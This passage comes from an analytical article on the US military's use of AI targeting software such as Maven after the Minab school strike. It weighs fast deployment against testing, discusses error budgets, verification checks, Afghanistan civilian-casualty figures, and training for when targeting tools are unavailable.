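Steckler adds that a military may not have time to catch up once a major war begins. Using AI well requires new doctrine, training and supply chains, which even unlimited money cannot produce quickly. Kane and Chaudhry want much more testing, but they agree that the Pentagon was right to remove many of the old barriers.

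A calculation with invented numbers shows when fast deployment should take priority over testing. Suppose a tool saves ten lives a month and its errors kill two people, for a net gain of eight lives. Delaying it for three months of testing then loses 24 lives. If testing halves the deaths from errors, it saves one life a month, so the tool has to stay in use for two years to make up for the delay. Many AI models are out of date before then. But if the errors kill six people a month, the delay loses 12 lives and testing saves three a month, which makes up for the delay in four months.

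The case for speed is therefore good for tools whose mistakes are rare or mild, such as software that plans deliveries. It is weaker for tools that select targets, and weakest where one error could start a war. Weighing speed against error also requires testing the tool to learn how often it fails.

### The case for more testing

Testing can speed up adoption in the long run. Steckler argues that trust will determine how widely soldiers use AI, and that gutting the Pentagon's testing capacity could discourage them. Kane and Chaudhry likewise expect soldiers to bypass a model if nobody has identified how it fails. They also point out that a single test before deployment doesn't suit models that change constantly.

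On a benchmark cited as evidence of unreliability, leading models invented answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions, depending on the model. That research dates from spring 2025, so it is better evidence that testing matters than of how today's models perform.

The laws of war require an attacker to take all feasible precautions to verify a target. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons learned from the Minab school strike* argues that an army which uses AI for targeting must therefore also verify that the AI is accurate and reliable.

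Brian Hudson, writing for Foreign Policy in Focus, proposes borrowing the "error budget" from software engineering. When a service fails more often than its owners have agreed to accept, they stop releasing new versions until they understand the problem. The Pentagon instead extended Maven's use across the military while the Minab inquiry was still open. Under Hudson's rule, the people who run the programme would face consequences for grave errors. But an enemy who knew the rule could stage incidents to stop the upgrades, and a freeze on new versions might also delay the repair.

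Testing the software alone would probably have missed the Minab error, because Maven seems to have handled the record as its designers intended. A better test would cover the whole process. In an exercise run at the pace of a real campaign, organisers could plant 20 false records among 1,000 and count how many the staff caught.

### Do any of the safeguards work?

According to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven after Minab. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. The military has also added more public information and tightened its reviews of planned targets.

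These changes address the right problem, but nobody has published error rates from before and after they were made. Maven still can't correct the master databases, so the same false record could mislead someone who uses another system.

Some targeting experts suggest automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps. Such a check might well have flagged the Minab school, whose play area had been visible for years. It would also add little work. If it flagged 50 of 1,000 targets and each took half an hour to review, the reviews would take 25 hours in total. But it would do little to protect a school that is missing from the maps, and little against an enemy who edits them.

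The best evidence that safeguards can save lives comes from Afghanistan, before the current AI tools existed. In July 2009 General Stanley McChrystal, the American commander there, restricted air strikes on houses, and some soldiers complained that the rules put them in danger. By the UN's count, air strikes killed 552 civilians in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010, even though the number of foreign troops rose sharply and the fighting grew worse. Other changes may have contributed, but a fall of more than two-thirds in two years would be hard to explain without the restrictions.

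Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties in Afghanistan for the US military, argues that checking the results of strikes is the most important safeguard. A force that doesn't find out whom it killed cannot tell which of its other safeguards are failing. Minab partly supports him. The first damage assessments pointed to the error within a week, whereas Haun learned only after 11 years that he had bombed a barn full of sheep in Kosovo. But a check prevents the next error only if the people choosing targets learn the result, and Central Command reportedly kept much of the Minab findings from them.

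His argument applies best to errors that a force is likely to repeat, such as outdated records. It applies less well to the Chinese ship, where a first mistake could be disastrous, so the check had to come before the boarding.

In British practice, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, Summers (2026) calls on allied governments to agree now which of these judgements must stay with people. This could prevent lawful but foolish strikes, though it would not help advisers who have been given a false description of the target.

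### Practising without the network

A force also needs to know how to work when its tools are unavailable or suspect. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching midshipmen to navigate by the stars in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly over concerns about attacks on GPS. A sextant is far less precise than a satellite receiver but accurate enough to get a ship across an ocean.

Targeting has no equally simple fallback. If the Army's 20-person targeting cell had to go back to the methods that took 2,000 people in 2003, it might produce 1 per cent of its usual output. At that rate, a force used to 340 targets a day would have three or four.

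Training can't make up a gap that large, but it can prepare commanders to choose the few targets that matter most and keep enough people in practice to develop those targets properly. An exercise could cut off the software without warning for two days and measure how many correct targets the staff still produced. No public figures show how often American targeting units practise this way.

Neither error was caused by a network failure, so this training would not have prevented them directly. It might have helped indirectly, because people who have built a target file by hand know to ask how old the picture is.
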